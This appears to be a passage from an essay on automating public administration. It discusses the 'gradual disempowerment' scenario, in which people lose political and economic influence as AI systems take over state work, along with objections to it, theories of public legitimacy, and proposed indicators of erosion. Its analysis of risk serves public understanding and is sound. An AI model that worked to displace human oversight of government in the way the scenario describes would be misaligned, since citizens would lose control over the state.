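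Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems do most of this work, governments will have less reason to look after citizens, and citizens will have less power to make them. Competition makes this hard to stop, because a State that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that doesn't. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Elections might continue while officials and politicians rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws. In the worst case, people would permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the State, and might die out.

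The main historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become more independent of their people. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how strong the effect would be. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built earlier can survive a new source of income. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to run the country, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

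Fully automated public decisions are relevant to only part of this argument. A German tax office that assesses the nurse's income by computer no longer needs a clerk for her file, but the State still needs her taxes. It would become independent of her only if people's work stopped being an important source of revenue. Much sooner than that, automated administration could reduce the number of officials able to refuse orders.

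Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises several objections to this and similar scenarios:

- They are largely technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops by its own momentum and society merely adapts.
- They include feedback that makes the danger worse, but not feedback that slows it down.
- They leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, which can quickly change public attitudes.
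- They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious conflict or organised opposition.

Jedlička thinks AI's development could branch, reverse or change abruptly as people react to it. He adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people respond to the prospect of very advanced AI, and not only from the AI itself.

Public administration offers some support for this. Residents in Flint got the city to drop its model, claimants in Michigan won compensation, and Australia abandoned Robodebt. But people won these disputes with votes, lawsuits and publicity, in States that still depended on their people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these means will become weaker, so past successes don't prove that people will keep winning such disputes.

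The second objection is also somewhat unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether one part of society could correct another, and explains why the attempt might backfire. For example, if the State taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from unemployment but make them dependent on the State. The objection about conflict is stronger, because it is hard to believe that millions of people would lose their influence without a fight. But Jedlička does not show that they would win. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment look less certain but gives little reason to dismiss it.

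### Decisions in the public's name

A program might preserve all four kinds of agency fairly well and still be the wrong sort of thing to make public decisions. Dorfman and Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public*, start from the difference between acting for people and acting in their name. A company that repairs a road acts for the residents, and a well-meaning foreign ruler may do so too. A public institution also acts in their name. In this theory, that means its decisions must reflect the citizens' perspectives, or at least be consistent with them, and must be attributable to the citizens, so that they can be held responsible.

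Dorfman and Harel conclude in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, a chapter of the same book, that decisions by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions in this sense. They think better performance would not change this, because public institutions have a value of their own that does not depend on outperforming the alternatives. If the only reason to have public officials were their efficiency or loyalty, a company or an AI system that did better could replace them.

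The theory is about what makes a decision genuinely public, not whether a tax notice is legally binding. It also seems too strict if applied to all software. Suppose a parliament debates and publishes every condition of a child benefit, and a program applies them. The citizens' representatives have decided who gets the money, and the citizens can recognise the rule as theirs. It is not obvious why having a clerk do the same calculation would make the decision more theirs.

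The argument is stronger against a learned model whose reasons nobody adopted, such as the one that quietly excluded a district from insulation grants. The residents could hardly recognise that exclusion as something they had done to themselves. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks how far machine learning compromises the public character of a decision. Because this is a question of degree, the answer can differ between the child benefit program and the insulation model.

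### Who is entitled to decide by program?

A friend who is good with money would probably manage your savings better than you do, but that doesn't entitle the friend to take them over. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) use an example like this to separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether someone uses power well, which includes fairness, accuracy and efficiency. The second, the question of legitimacy, is why that person may have the power at all. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three answers to the second question and find difficulties with each.

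Consent is the simplest justification for an automated decision, because a decision people freely agree to isn't imposed on them. But valid consent requires information and a reasonable alternative. A tenant who needs rent support can't apply to a competing State, and she may not know that a program is involved. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work for less important services, but not where the stakes are high.

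The philosopher John Rawls offers another answer. He thought that the basic rules of a society need reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, suggested that such *public reasons* could settle disagreements between those who use algorithms and those affected by them.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that these reasons are too general for most of the choices involved. Everyone may accept that courts should treat defendants equally, but this principle does not determine where a court should set the threshold on a risk score. A low threshold keeps more people in jail who would have committed no crime, and a high one releases more people who will commit one. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh these two mistakes against each other.

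Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen an equal influence on who holds power and within what limits. Voters don't have to design the software. Parliaments already authorise insurance companies and set conditions for them without fixing each premium, and they could treat automated systems the same way. Rich and well-organised people have more political influence than others, but Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic procedure is still better than none.

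This last approach fits public administration best, because many authorities already have the power they automate. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such power needs no second authorisation unless automation changes it substantially or gives some of it to somebody new. A tax office that calculates the same tax under the same statute therefore has a strong case that it needs none. The software company whose analyst set a town's ceiling for heating costs at 90 euros has no such case, because nobody authorised it to decide what is reasonable.

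### Do people accept it?

Public approval does not make a system legitimate in this sense, since people can be wrong about its legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect such mistakes: automated systems look objective, many are secret, and people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) instead calls power legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. That belief matters because authorities depend on voluntary cooperation. A system can work well and still meet resistance, as the one in Flint did.

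Survey answers need careful interpretation. In 2018, for example, most patients surveyed by the consulting firm Accenture preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Huq mentions this as a sign of public anxiety about machines. But virtual care can mean seeing a doctor on a screen, so the patients' preference is weak evidence of whether they would accept a decision by a computer.

To measure that, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same decision with the same reasons, and tell some groups that an official made it and others that a program did. They would need to include refusals, because people may be happy with any decision-maker who gives them what they want. They should also tell participants whether they could appeal to a person. Otherwise, someone who rejects the program may be objecting to having nobody to talk to.

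Explanations probably matter as well. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler that found people more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explained them intelligibly. Boehmer (2024) similarly warns that when political decisions are opaque, citizens may oppose them or withdraw from politics. If so, some of the resistance to automated decisions comes from the lack of explanation, and authorities could reduce it by giving proper reasons. They should not treat silence as acceptance, though, because people who don't complain may not know that a program took the decision, or may have given up on the State.

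### Signs of erosion

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and policymaking, and the effectiveness of democratic procedures. These measures suit a whole country better than a single office, and laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Four simpler measures would fit the kinds of agency at stake here.

| What to measure | What a bad sign looks like | Why the figure can mislead |
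|---|---|---|
| Share of cases no official considers | It rises for decisions where hardship or other unusual facts matter | It can also rise because simple cases arrive with better data |
| How often officials change the program's result | They almost never do, and miss errors that the office has planted | A low rate is also what a very good program would produce |
| Who can change a rule, and how fast | Only the supplier can, and a court ruling takes months to reach the program | A very fast change may mean that one person can make it unchecked |
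| How well staff decide sample cases without the system | They take longer and make more mistakes each year | Staff may do well on simple samples and fail on difficult cases |

The first two figures concern an official's judgement, and the third measures whether elected bodies and courts can put their decisions into effect. To measure the citizen's standing, an authority could also count how many objectors get an answer from someone with the power to change the result, and how long they wait. It is harder to measure whether officials would refuse an unlawful order. An authority could start by counting the people who would have to cooperate to change a rule, and checking whether any of them are outside the ministry's control.

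The German tax figures show why no single number is enough. Computers in Baden-Württemberg assessed about 750,000 income tax cases without an official in 2024. Assuming 20 minutes per case, officials would need 250,000 hours to assess them, or about 156 people working 1,600 hours a year. On that estimate, the state could return these cases to officials without rebuilding its tax administration, though the officials would still rely on software for the calculation. Without software, staff would have to calculate all 4.69 million of the state's income tax cases by hand.

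Authorities need staff who can still recognise a wrong result, explain the rule and decide an unusual case. This matters more than being able to go back to paper, which is unnecessary and which few authorities could do. An office could test these skills once a year by giving caseworkers a hundred old files with the program's recommendations removed and having experienced colleagues check the answers. If the results get worse each year, the office can have staff decide some ordinary files themselves again while it still has people who can teach the work.
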